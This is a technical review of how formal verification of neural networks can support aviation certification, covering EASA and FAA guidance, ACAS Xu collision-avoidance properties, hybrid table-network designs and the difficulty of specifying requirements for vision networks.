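In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) explain how they verified the estimator. They replaced each global property, which should hold for all inputs, with a set of local properties at the points in the test data. They wrote these local properties as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier. Their method combines abstract interpretation with simulations to find counterexamples. They conclude that their numerical results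 confirm the approach is applicable.

Replacing global properties with local ones is the weakest step in the argument. Kirov and colleagues call the local properties representative, but they leave to future work both collecting empirical evidence that the replacement is feasible and bounding the error it introduces. The stability queries in the public benchmark are also limited, because each varies at most 16 inputs and holds the others at their recorded values. The region a query covers has no width along the fixed inputs and therefore no volume, so even a million such proofs would cover none of the volume of the input space. The proofs are good evidence about disturbances to a few sensor readings in situations like those in the test data, but they do not show stability over the whole ODD, which LM-12 requires.

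EASA claims more broadly in its summary that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. In Issue 02, these subjects correspond to LM-12, LM-13 and LM-10 respectively. When it announced the report, EASA also mentioned the stability of learning algorithms, the subject of LM-11. The study also covered data quality but, according to Cofer's outline, used statistical methods for that part.

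The claim is about what the methods could do, and EASA did not grant credit for the results. Cofer lists proposing formal methods as anticipated means of compliance among Collins's goals. EASA says the report tries to motivate opportunities "from a theoretical perspective", without recommending particular methods or tools. The network is used on the ground, which also limits what the study can show about flight functions. An overestimate of a bearing's life could delay a replacement, but maintenance staff have time to inspect the part and compare other evidence. Ladner and colleagues mention that a similar estimator could inform pilots during flight, when there would be less opportunity to check it.

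### The bearing networks and current verifiers

EASA concluded from ForMuLA that the tools needed further development, especially for models with many inputs. The tools have since made good progress on the bearing networks. Collins's benchmark of these three networks appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and was still in use in 2026, when the two leading verifiers settled every query about them.

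Running time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for the bearing estimator at these disturbance sizes. An applicant could generate many more local queries and expect answers to most of them. In a certification project, engineers would have to respond to each counterexample by correcting the network, restricting its use or showing that the requirement was stricter than necessary.

### MLEAP and the changes since Issue 02

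ForMuLA contributed to a larger EASA project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP between May 2022 and May 2024, with about €1.5 million from the EU. They studied representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms. EASA chose three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones, and inspecting parts by camera. The collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, is the best suited to proof because its networks take only a few numbers as inputs. For the other two, engineers would first have to describe acceptable variations in speech or images.

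The MLEAP project assessed methods and tools and produced a practical version of EASA's W-shaped process. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the aim as a set of recommendations, and EASA said the findings would support its rulemaking and its work with EUROCAE. The findings are therefore advice for rulemakers and do not entitle an applicant to credit for using a particular formal tool. Issue 02, which used the project's early results, left the means of compliance for LM-13 open to refinement by MLEAP. It borrows more specifically on data. For example, it adopts the project's conclusion that an applicant must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement. That supports treating data quality as something proofs cannot establish.

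EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August 2026. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team. The proposed Issue 03 adds advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent during the operation. It also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning.

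A verifier works the same way on a network trained by reinforcement learning, because a proof about fixed weights doesn't depend on how training produced them. Proofs could be more valuable for these networks, since there may be no list of correct answers to test them against. But these networks often control something, so a proof of safe operation also depends on a model of the aircraft. More automation makes an error that the proof's assumptions left out more dangerous, because there may be no pilot watching for it.

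The concept paper is still guidance, but NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposed specifications in response to the AI Act, is part of formal rulemaking. EASA intends the specifications to start by supporting the aviation domains that the Act identifies, and hopes to extend the framework to others. Once EASA adopts them, applicants will have to check any argument based on the wording of Issue 02 against the new text.

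### The FAA's characteristics

The FAA starts from the finished product and looks at the six characteristics that Bezzecchi and colleagues report. If precision means how close the outputs are to the correct values, the trained altitude limiter shows which of these characteristics a proof can bound.

| Characteristic | Can a proof bound it? | Result for the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Yes, if the correct output is known for every input | The error is at most 42 feet |
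| Behaviour inside and outside the ODD | Yes, for any inputs that engineers can describe | The target never exceeds 40,980 feet |
| Expected error | Only from above | The average error is at most 42 feet |
| Level of confidence | No | None |
| Sensitivity to changes in the input | Yes | The target changes by less than one foot per foot |
| Completeness of the data | No | None |

The bound on expected error follows from the bound on precision, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. The bound may be far from the true average, which depends on the altitudes crews select, and the proof contains no information about those. If crews select only altitudes between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, every error lies between 22 and 27 feet, and so does the average.

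If a proof's assumptions are true and the tool is correct, the proved property is certain to hold, but the proof does not show how much confidence to place in a failure rate estimated from flight data. An applicant who proved every property in the table would still need a statistical argument for that rate.

The FAA would probably give more weight to proofs about the inference model than to proofs about the trained one, because it wants evidence from the deployed system. In EASA's terms, IMP-06 and IMP-09 are closer to the FAA's concern than LM-12 is. The two agencies' demands would also reveal different things about the bearing estimator. Its stability queries give useful bounds on sensitivity around recorded data, and its if-then properties limit its behaviour over stated ranges. Neither bounds its precision, since engineers do not know the correct remaining life for every set of sensor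 readings.

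## Specifications for networks with few inputs

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of whether proved properties can form a complete set of requirements. The networks have only a few inputs, each with a known range, and engineers had a table of correct answers before they trained any network. Cofer classes collision avoidance as a function where a network is not strictly necessary but saves memory or computing time.

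### The early ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that issues advisories to turn left or right. Its developers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with stated probabilities. They then calculated in advance which advisories would best reduce collisions without causing unnecessary alerts. The result is a table that scores every advisory in every listed situation.

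The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a version about 180 times smaller still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The early version that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reluplex* needs less than 3 megabytes. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and the same five inputs:

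| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | ρ | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading | θ | −π to π radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading | ψ | −π to π radians |
| Speed of the aircraft | v_own | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | v_int | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

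Two more quantities determine which network the system uses. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. A weak left or right turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

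Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that these tests could not rule out faults in the networks, because the networks' inputs vary continuously.

### Ten properties, then and now

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and used Reluplex to search for inputs that violated them. Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft:

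if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then clear of conflict does not have the lowest score.

Property 7 covers every input to one network, which the system uses when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds. It requires that neither strong turn ever has the lowest score.

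The table compares the 2017 results with those Ladner and colleagues published for the 2026 verification competition. The third column gives the share of a network's input space that each property covers, calculated from the ranges above.

| No. | Situation and requirement | Inputs covered | Result in 2017 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | Held for 41 networks, 4 timeouts (110 hours) | Holds for all 45 |
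| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 1 in 5,000 | Violated by 35 of 36 (23 hours) | Violated by 39 of 45 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching: clear of conflict is not the best | 1 in 40 million | Held for all 42 tested (8 hours) | Holds for 42 of 45 |
| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead, moving away: clear of conflict is not the best | None by volume | Held for all 42 tested (3 hours) | Holds for 42 of 45 |
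| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 in 180 million | Held (5 hours) | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 in 2,000 | Held (50 hours) | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | All | Timeout | Violated |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 in 900 | Violated (11 hours) | Violated |
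| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously weak right: strong left | 1 in 30 million | Held (28 hours) | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 in 29,000 | Held (6 hours) | Holds |

The runs that finished in 2017 took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 alone averaged 2.7 hours per network. In 2026 PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each, though newer hardware accounts for some of the difference. Three tools settled every query about these networks within the 116-second limit, so computing time is no longer an obstacle here.

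The violations show how hard it is to write the properties correctly. When 35 networks violated property 2, Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The 2026 tools found a violation in only 34 of the same 36 networks, so one of the two sets of results contains an error, unless the network files changed in between. For properties 3 and 4, Katz and colleagues left out the three networks for situations where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and vertical separation will last at least 60 seconds. The competition included these networks, and all three violate both properties. Clear of conflict is a reasonable advisory when the aircraft are well separated in height, so the mistake was probably to apply the properties to these networks.

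Property 8 has a counterexample, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 7, the only property that covered a whole network, had been too hard for Reluplex, but the verifier α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Somebody therefore has to judge whether an unnecessary strong turn in that situation matters.

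### What the properties leave open

A property's share of the input space is the product of its shares of the five ranges. Property 1 covers 7.9% of the distances, 5% of the aircraft's speeds, 5% of the intruder's speeds and all of the angles, so its share is

0.079 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0002.

Property 4's input region has no volume because it fixes ψ at exactly zero. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network. For the other 40 networks, the only requirements are properties 1 to 4, which leave more than 99.9% of the input space unconstrained.

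The largest region that the properties cover does not include the situations that occur most often in flight. If it did, volume could understate the properties' value. The region belongs to Properties 1 and 2, which apply only when the aircraft flies faster than 1,145 feet per second. According to Christensen and colleagues, the standard that RTCA published for ACAS Xu in 2020 covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. An aircraft within that limit would never enter the region.

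Where the properties do apply, most of them restrict the output only a little. For example, properties 1 to 4 would all hold for a network that ignored its inputs and always returned a score of 0 for strong right, 1,000 for clear of conflict and 2,000 for everything else. This network would make the aircraft fly in circles, yet it could replace any of the 40 networks without failing a proof.

DO-333 requires requirements to be complete for every input condition and for every output, and the ten properties meet neither criterion. They are useful checks on particular behaviour, but they could not replace structural coverage.

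Local robustness proofs do not easily make up for a missing specification. Katz and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary points. At the first point, they found an input within a distance of 0.05, measured in the network's scaled inputs, that produced a different advisory, and they proved that there was none within 0.025. They concluded that engineers would have to set acceptable distances individually for different inputs. Someone would also have to supply the correct advisory at each point, which itself requires a specification.

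### Passing every property and colliding

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories. Property 3 shows how much this matters. The two aircraft approach each other at no less than 980 + 960 = 1,940 feet per second, so at a distance of 1,800 feet they have at most 0.93 seconds left. In that time a strong turn moves an aircraft flying at 980 feet per second sideways by about

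½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet,

where 0.052 is 3 degrees per second expressed in radians. A network could therefore return clear of conflict until the intruder was 1,801 feet away, then order a strong turn, and satisfy property 3. The turn would come too late to make much difference. If the network had ordered the same turn at 30,000 feet, the aircraft would have had about 15 seconds, enough to turn through 45 degrees.

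Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier situations could lead to them. Where they could not rule out a collision, they made the cells smaller. They found encounters in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision.

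They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory at once, and an intruder that always flew straight, all of which favoured the networks. A system that fails under these conditions has no margin for late responses or sensor errors. However, the networks were an early research version, so the result is not evidence that equipment built to the later ACAS Xu standard is unsafe. It is also consistent with the earlier proofs, because none of the proved properties required the aircraft to avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues had suggested combining their method with an analysis of safe regions to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

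### A Boeing network without a table

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev encountered a similar problem in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (2023), where they analysed a Boeing network with Marabou, a later verifier from the developers of Reluplex. According to Cofer's slides, the aircraft always turns away when it and the intruder fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, as the engineers expected. But the slides also report that the aircraft does not turn away when an intruder is approaching and the two are at the minimum distance.

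The second result was unintended behaviour, which the verifier could find only because someone had written a property about approaching intruders. A team that had checked only aircraft flying in the same direction would have had a valid proof but missed the fault. Cofer lists coverage of the input space as a question the study left open. The study also left open how to improve the results of reinforcement learning, which gives engineers no table of advisories to compare the network with.

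### The original table as the specification

Engineers can use the ACAS Xu table as the specification instead of inventing properties one by one. The table contains scores for a grid of situations, and the original system interpolates between neighbouring grid points. The table and the interpolation rule give an advisory for every input within the table's range and determine which inputs should produce each advisory. The specification therefore meets both parts of DO-333's completeness requirement.

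Comparing the network with the table also settles disputes like the one over property 2. If both give the same advisory, the behaviour is intended; if not, it is an error. But the network's boundaries between advisories will almost never coincide exactly with the table's, so a network required to match the table perfectly would fail somewhere along nearly every boundary. Engineers would need either a tolerance near the boundaries or a way to correct the disagreements.

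Using the table as the requirement has another drawback. Katz and colleagues report that a network sometimes performs better than the table because its outputs vary continuously. Under this requirement, each such improvement counts as an error.

The applicant must also show that the table, which serves as the low-level requirements in DO-178C's terms, complies with the high-level requirement to avoid collisions without unnecessary alerts. Proving that a network matches the table provides no evidence of this compliance, but engineers can study the table without the network, by simulation and other means.

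### A hybrid of network and table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and others, 2021) describes a hybrid design that corrects the disagreements. As Christensen and colleagues explain, the grid values divide the input space into boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that every advisory the network can produce there is consistent with the table. If the table gives weak left throughout a box, for example, the network must give that advisory for every input in it. The designers store the table's entries for any box where the proof fails.

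In flight, a small program first checks whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry; otherwise it runs the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the table everywhere, even though the network alone does not. If a proof is inconclusive for a box, the system uses the table there, which takes some memory but doesn't affect safety. Damour and others could therefore use a fast, incomplete verifier for most boxes and slower, complete ones only where it failed.

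This design comes closest of those available to what DO-333 requires. Every input has a specified output, and the proofs cover whole regions instead of isolated points. The program that checks the boxes is ordinary code, which DO-333 already covers.

The demonstration covered only part of the problem. Damour and others fixed the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only situations in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. This left three varying inputs and 304,000 boxes. Dividing each speed range into ten intervals would multiply the number of boxes by 100, to about 30 million. At one second per box, the proofs would take almost a year on a single computer, and covering the other values of vertical separation time would multiply the work again. Many computers could share the work, so the full problem looks possible, though it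 would take a lot of computing. Nobody has yet shown how many boxes the system would have to store.

In 2022 Gabreau and others proposed a certification argument for the hybrid that links each piece of evidence to the objectives of the draft standard for machine learning. They treat exact agreement with the table as exhaustive verification against the requirements. The proposal comes from the designers' side, and Christensen and colleagues do not mention any decision on it by an authority.

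### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center remove the regions between grid points by rounding each input to the nearest value on a fixed list before running the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so engineers can run the network on every one. They store the right advisory wherever the network is wrong, and the system looks for a stored advisory before it runs the network. Christensen and colleagues call this combination a safety net.

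They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which orders turns, and VCAS, which orders climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for all networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored advisories | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

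Both systems would fit in the flight management computer's 512 megabytes. Most of the memory VCAS needs is due to its storage format, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a simpler one would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. A poor network only lengthens the list of stored advisories and does not make the system less correct.

This design needs no neural network verifier, since checking every case of a finite function is a proof. Each possible input has one specified output, so the requirements are complete in DO-333's sense. Christensen and colleagues also claim that the design meets many of EASA's learning assurance objectives. Their claim is strong for LM-10, on meeting the requirements, because they check the network against the table at every point. The system only gives the network inputs that the engineers have checked, so the claim is also reasonable for LM-04, on generalisation,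 if EASA accepts a non-statistical guarantee.

The claim is weaker for LM-12, which concerns stability. Agreement at every grid point does not mean that small input changes have small effects. If the table gives weak left at one point and weak right at the next, a slight sensor error near their midpoint reverses the turn, and the safety net reproduces such jumps exactly.

The rounding also becomes part of the specification. HCAS lists directions 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, a 4.5-degree change moves the intruder's assumed position sideways by about 3,100 feet. The original system interpolates between grid points to avoid such jumps. An applicant would have to show that the system still avoids collisions when its inputs are rounded, and agreement at the grid points is not evidence of this. A finer grid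 would reduce the problem but use more memory.

The other uncertainty is whether the stored advisories would fit in memory for a larger system. HCAS holds both speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid covering the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, more than 20,000 times as many as HCAS. Testing them all at the speed they measured on a desktop processor would take less than seven hours, so the checking is practical. But if a network were wrong at 0.35% of these points, as in HCAS, the system would have to store about 4.2 million advisories for that network. At four bytes for each input and one for the advisory, they would fill nearly 90 megabytes, and six such networks would exceed the memory of the flight management computer. The error rate could be higher or lower, since nobody has trained networks on the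 full grid.

### Avoiding collisions as the requirement

A network like Boeing's is not based on a table, so engineers need another source of requirements. The obvious one is the purpose of the system. Starting from any situation in a stated set, the aircraft must never come too close to the intruder. Checking this closed-loop requirement would have exposed the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Unlike a requirement that a score stay below 1,500, it also directly concerns what the safety assessment evaluates.

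A proof that a collision avoidance network keeps two aircraft a safe distance apart depends on a model of both aircraft. The applicant has to justify the model's assumptions about how quickly the network's own aircraft responds, how accurate its sensors are and what the other aircraft may do. No system can guarantee a safe distance if the other aircraft can make any manoeuvre, but a proof that assumes it only flies straight covers few real encounters. The applicant also has to choose the set of starting states carefully, because no system can prevent a collision that is one second away.

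Closed-loop avoidance properties can be proved for small systems. Christensen and colleagues report that Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HCAS and VCAS in 2019. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

Closed-loop safety is still not a complete set of requirements. It allows an aircraft to turn away from every intruder, however distant, so it would permit the unnecessary strong turn that violates property 7. Engineers could add that the network must output "clear of conflict" whenever flying straight on would keep the aircraft far enough apart. The requirements would then define which advisories are acceptable in every situation, but would often allow more than one. An authority would have to decide whether this satisfies DO-333, which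 refers to "the required output" for each input condition.

Another approach is to check the network's decisions during flight. Cofer describes a demonstration with two Boeing aircraft in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid the intruder. A separate monitoring program predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the plans and could switch to the backup. The team also tested a deliberately defective network. With this arrangement, the network's requirements could remain incomplete as long as those for the monitor and the backup were complete. Both are conventional software, so DO-333 as written would apply to them, but the applicant would earn credit for proofs about those programs, not about the network.

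## Camera images and the missing specification

Each input to a collision avoidance network is a physical quantity, such as a distance or a speed, so engineers can write requirements in terms of the inputs. The inputs to a vision network are pixel brightness values, but its requirements concern runways, signs and other aircraft. Cofer calls perception the "hardest to verify" use of machine learning in aviation because of the networks' size and requirements.

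### Why pixel values cannot express the requirement

Even a very small vision network has this problem. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, describes a hypothetical system from GE that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Its network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. The input is a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers between 0 and 1.

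Suppose a network with this input has to detect the runway whenever it is visible. To prove that it does, engineers need a set X that contains every image in which the runway is visible and no others. Even 128 pixels with 256 shades of grey can form more than 10³⁰⁸ different images, so nobody can list them. A rule that defined X would have to cover wet and dry asphalt, worn paint, shadows and every position of the aircraft. Such a rule would itself be a perfect runway detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

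At such a low resolution, two aircraft positions with different correct angles can produce the same image, and no network can then return the correct angle for both. "Visible" is also ambiguous, because a person looking at the full camera frame may see a runway that has disappeared from the reduced image.

The requirement "Detect the runway whenever it is visible" does not meet DO-333's first condition, exact notation. A sound verifier cannot fix this, because soundness only guarantees that a proof is correct for the formula the verifier receives. Engineers can replace the requirement with an exact formula about pixels, but they must then show that the formula is a conservative representation of the requirement, so that any network that satisfies the formula also detects the runway whenever it is visible.

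### What local robustness proves about an image

The usual substitute is local robustness around an image that a person has labelled "runway". Engineers prove that the network still outputs "runway" when each pixel changes by up to δ. The property is exact, and a proof rules out errors caused by slight sensor noise on that image. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, agree that pixel noise can represent realistic sensor errors but point out that it misses changes in brightness, saturation and scale.

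Suppose the painted markings on a runway have a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt 0.3. Light haze might turn each pixel into a blend of 70% its original brightness and 30% a uniform pale grey of brightness 0.8.

| Change to the image | Largest change in any pixel |
|---|---|
| Disturbance in the 2026 competition's transformer benchmark | 0.004 |
| Light haze | 0.15 |
| Every pixel becomes the same grey (0.6) | 0.3 |
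| The view shifts sideways by one pixel | 0.6 |

The haze is nearly 40 times larger than the disturbance in the benchmark. Increasing δ does not solve the problem, because once δ reaches 0.3, the box around the labelled image includes a uniformly grey picture with no visible runway, and the property would require the network to report one. A shift of one pixel needs a δ of 0.6, so any box that covers the shift also includes the grey picture. The box has the wrong shape because it lets every pixel change independently, while haze and movement change many pixels together.

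Glare can greatly affect the GE study's images. The network's creators divided each camera frame into 128 squares of 256 pixels and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square. A reflection covering one sixteenth of a square can therefore completely determine that square's value, making dark asphalt appear white.

As with numerical inputs, a robust answer can be wrong, for example if the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway throughout the box. A network that is right near every labelled image but wrong everywhere else would pass every local robustness query. Local robustness proofs are therefore not a conservative representation of the requirement, no matter how many an applicant collects.

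### Haze and rotation as inputs

A set of images with a better shape comes from describing the variation itself. For the haze above, each pixel p becomes

p′ = (1 − t)p + 0.8t, with t between 0 and 0.3.

Engineers can put this calculation in front of the network as an extra layer with fixed weights. The verifier then varies only the number t, and every image it checks is a hazy version of the original. Changes in brightness and contrast have the same form.

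Rotation is harder, because a pixel's value can jump when an edge passes over it. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 verification competition handles this by using detailed three-dimensional maps of indoor rooms to calculate the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves or turns slightly. Those ranges form the input box. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples to six.

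However, the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in a millionth of a second. The ranges also ignore how pixels vary together, so the box includes images that no camera position would produce.

A proof of this kind assumes that the formula describes the real variation. The haze formula uses the same t for every pixel, but real haze hides the far end of a runway more than the near end. The proof still starts from one labelled image and covers only the variations engineers thought of. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous flight company Xwing, add that some methods for such variations change how the network is trained or need a full model of how images form, which may be impractical.

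### Images from a generative model

Engineers can train a second network to produce images instead of starting from labelled ones. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by Sydney Katz and others, applies this to an aircraft that taxis by camera. A generator learns from example images to produce the image the camera would capture from a given position and heading. Two further inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings.

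Joining the generator to the controller creates one network with only four inputs. Engineers can then write requirements about the aircraft instead of pixels, for example that it must steer right when it is more than a metre left of the centreline. They can also add a model of the aircraft's motion and analyse the closed loop.

α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 queries about this combined network in the 2026 competition and refuted the other. But the queries only test whether the controller stays close to a simpler linear approximation in particular regions, so the proofs do not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

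The method assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver from each position. A generator trained on dry taxiways may be unable to produce wet ones, and a proof would then not cover them. The generator may also draw the scene incorrectly. Another benchmark in the competition uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved that the two distances agree closely enough in eight of 21 queries and found a disagreement in 12. Either network could have caused the disagreements, and the benchmark's creators chose the tolerances, so 12 of 21 is not a failure rate, but the result does mean that an applicant cannot assume that a generator is accurate.

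### Images from geometry

If engineers know an object's shape, they can calculate its image without training a generator. In a simple camera, an object of width w at distance z appears fw/z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a runway 30 metres wide appears 20 pixels wide from 1,500 metres. Engineers can then write an exact requirement for a network that estimates distance, in a form that meets DO-333's first condition: for every distance z in a stated range, the estimate from the calculated image must be within 100 metres of z.

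In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) used camera geometry this way for automatic landing. They expressed the calculation as a network with hand-set weights and joined that network to the landing controller, which turned the closed-loop requirement into several robustness queries that existing verifiers could handle. They used the method to verify properties of a trained network.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) describes a way to estimate a camera's full position and orientation relative to a flat object, such as a traffic sign or runway marking. A fixed calculation projects the object's corners onto the image and finds the pixels inside its outline to produce a black-and-white picture. The method uses these pictures to train an estimator with a certified limit on its error. In tests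 with a traffic sign and an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness instead of ordinary frames, the estimates were consistent with the certified limit.

The limit holds only if the object is completely visible, any two positions that produce the same image are close together, and the real image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. In the runway example, an apparent width of 21 pixels instead of 20 reduces the estimated distance by 71 metres, to 1,429 metres. Worn paint, tyre marks or haze could easily cause a one-pixel error.

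The geometric model thus resolves the failure of DO-333's first condition, but the third condition requires the applicant to state and justify every assumption the model introduces. An applicant cannot prove that images of real runways will always stay within the noise limit, because the proof would again require a mathematical description of everything the camera might see. The practical alternative is to compare calculated images with a large sample of real ones and argue statistically that the differences will stay small.

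### Contracts on perception error

In a perception contract, engineers assume that the vision network's estimate is never wrong by more than a stated amount and prove that the rest of the system is safe under that assumption. The proof does not include images.

Suppose an aircraft is d metres from the centreline and the network's estimate is d + e. If the controller removes half of the estimated deviation each second, the new deviation is

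d − ½(d + e) = ½(d − e).

If the error e never exceeds 1 metre in either direction, an aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the centreline stays within 1 metre of it. An aircraft that starts 3 metres away is within 2 metres after one second, 1.5 metres after two and 1.25 metres after three. The proof is short and applies to any camera and any network. If engineers retrain the network, they only need new evidence about its error.

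Santa Cruz and colleagues describe several ways to support such contracts. One is conformal prediction, which uses errors on sample data to set a limit that future errors will stay within with a stated probability. They object that these guarantees are only probabilistic, and they also criticise work on safe controllers that assumes a limit on perception error "rather than deriving such bounds from first principles". Their geometric method could supply the limit, but only for images that meet its conditions. The statistical question would then be how often images meet those conditions, instead of how often errors stay within the limit.

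The amount of evidence needed depends on how serious a failure would be. In an illustrative hazard assessment, Durand and colleagues allow a vision system to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches, while functions whose failure would be catastrophic may fail only once in a billion. If a system completes n independent approaches without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free approaches, and showing one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

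Durand and colleagues propose reducing the number of tests with a statistical verifier, which chooses simulated cases where failures are more likely and fits a simple model of when the system fails. Its developers have demonstrated it on a simulated landing system. The resulting estimate depends on the simulator, and Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator that supplies data. Because this work produces a probability and not a proof, DO-333's only role in judging it is to require that the assumption be justified.

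### Object detectors and current verifiers

An object detector marks each object it finds with a box and a label, so its requirements must cover more than a single output. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general way to state robustness for such networks.

The 2026 competition included a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. The network takes a 52 × 52 colour image (8,112 numbers) and predicts five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after a small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries and did not settle the other six.

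This is good progress on a hard type of network, but the property is weaker than what a landing system needs. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the property allows the box to be in the wrong place and the network to report objects that aren't there. It also covers only the network's raw output, while a complete detector then discards duplicate boxes. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process, but its method is probabilistic, so it does not establish that a property holds in every case, which DO-333 requires of a formal analysis.

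Collins Aerospace has offered a more realistic test for verifiers, a detector for maritime search and rescue. It has 1.8 million parameters and takes 1.2 million input numbers, about 150 times as many as the reduced YOLO takes. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all six properties tested, so the results do not show whether the tools could prove a true property at this scale.

In 2023 Durand and colleagues considered formal verifiers too slow and limited for real aerospace networks. The proofs about a network with 138 million parameters have since made part of that judgement out of date, though some of the changes considered in those proofs were small. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that scaling to large models and limited real-world validation were persistent problems.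 Cofer suggests moving from "pixel space" to "scenario space", in which engineers describe scenes in a scripting language and measure how many kinds of scene the training data cover. This would describe the data better, but it would not by itself provide a formula for a verifier to check.

### The runway-alignment study

Paul and colleagues assumed that their runway-alignment system was level A, because steering an aircraft wrongly after touchdown could be catastrophic. They did not prove any property of the network, although it was unusually well suited to proof. It has fewer than 20,000 parameters, and its creators had reduced the images to 8 × 16 pixels so they could analyse it with the verifier Marabou.

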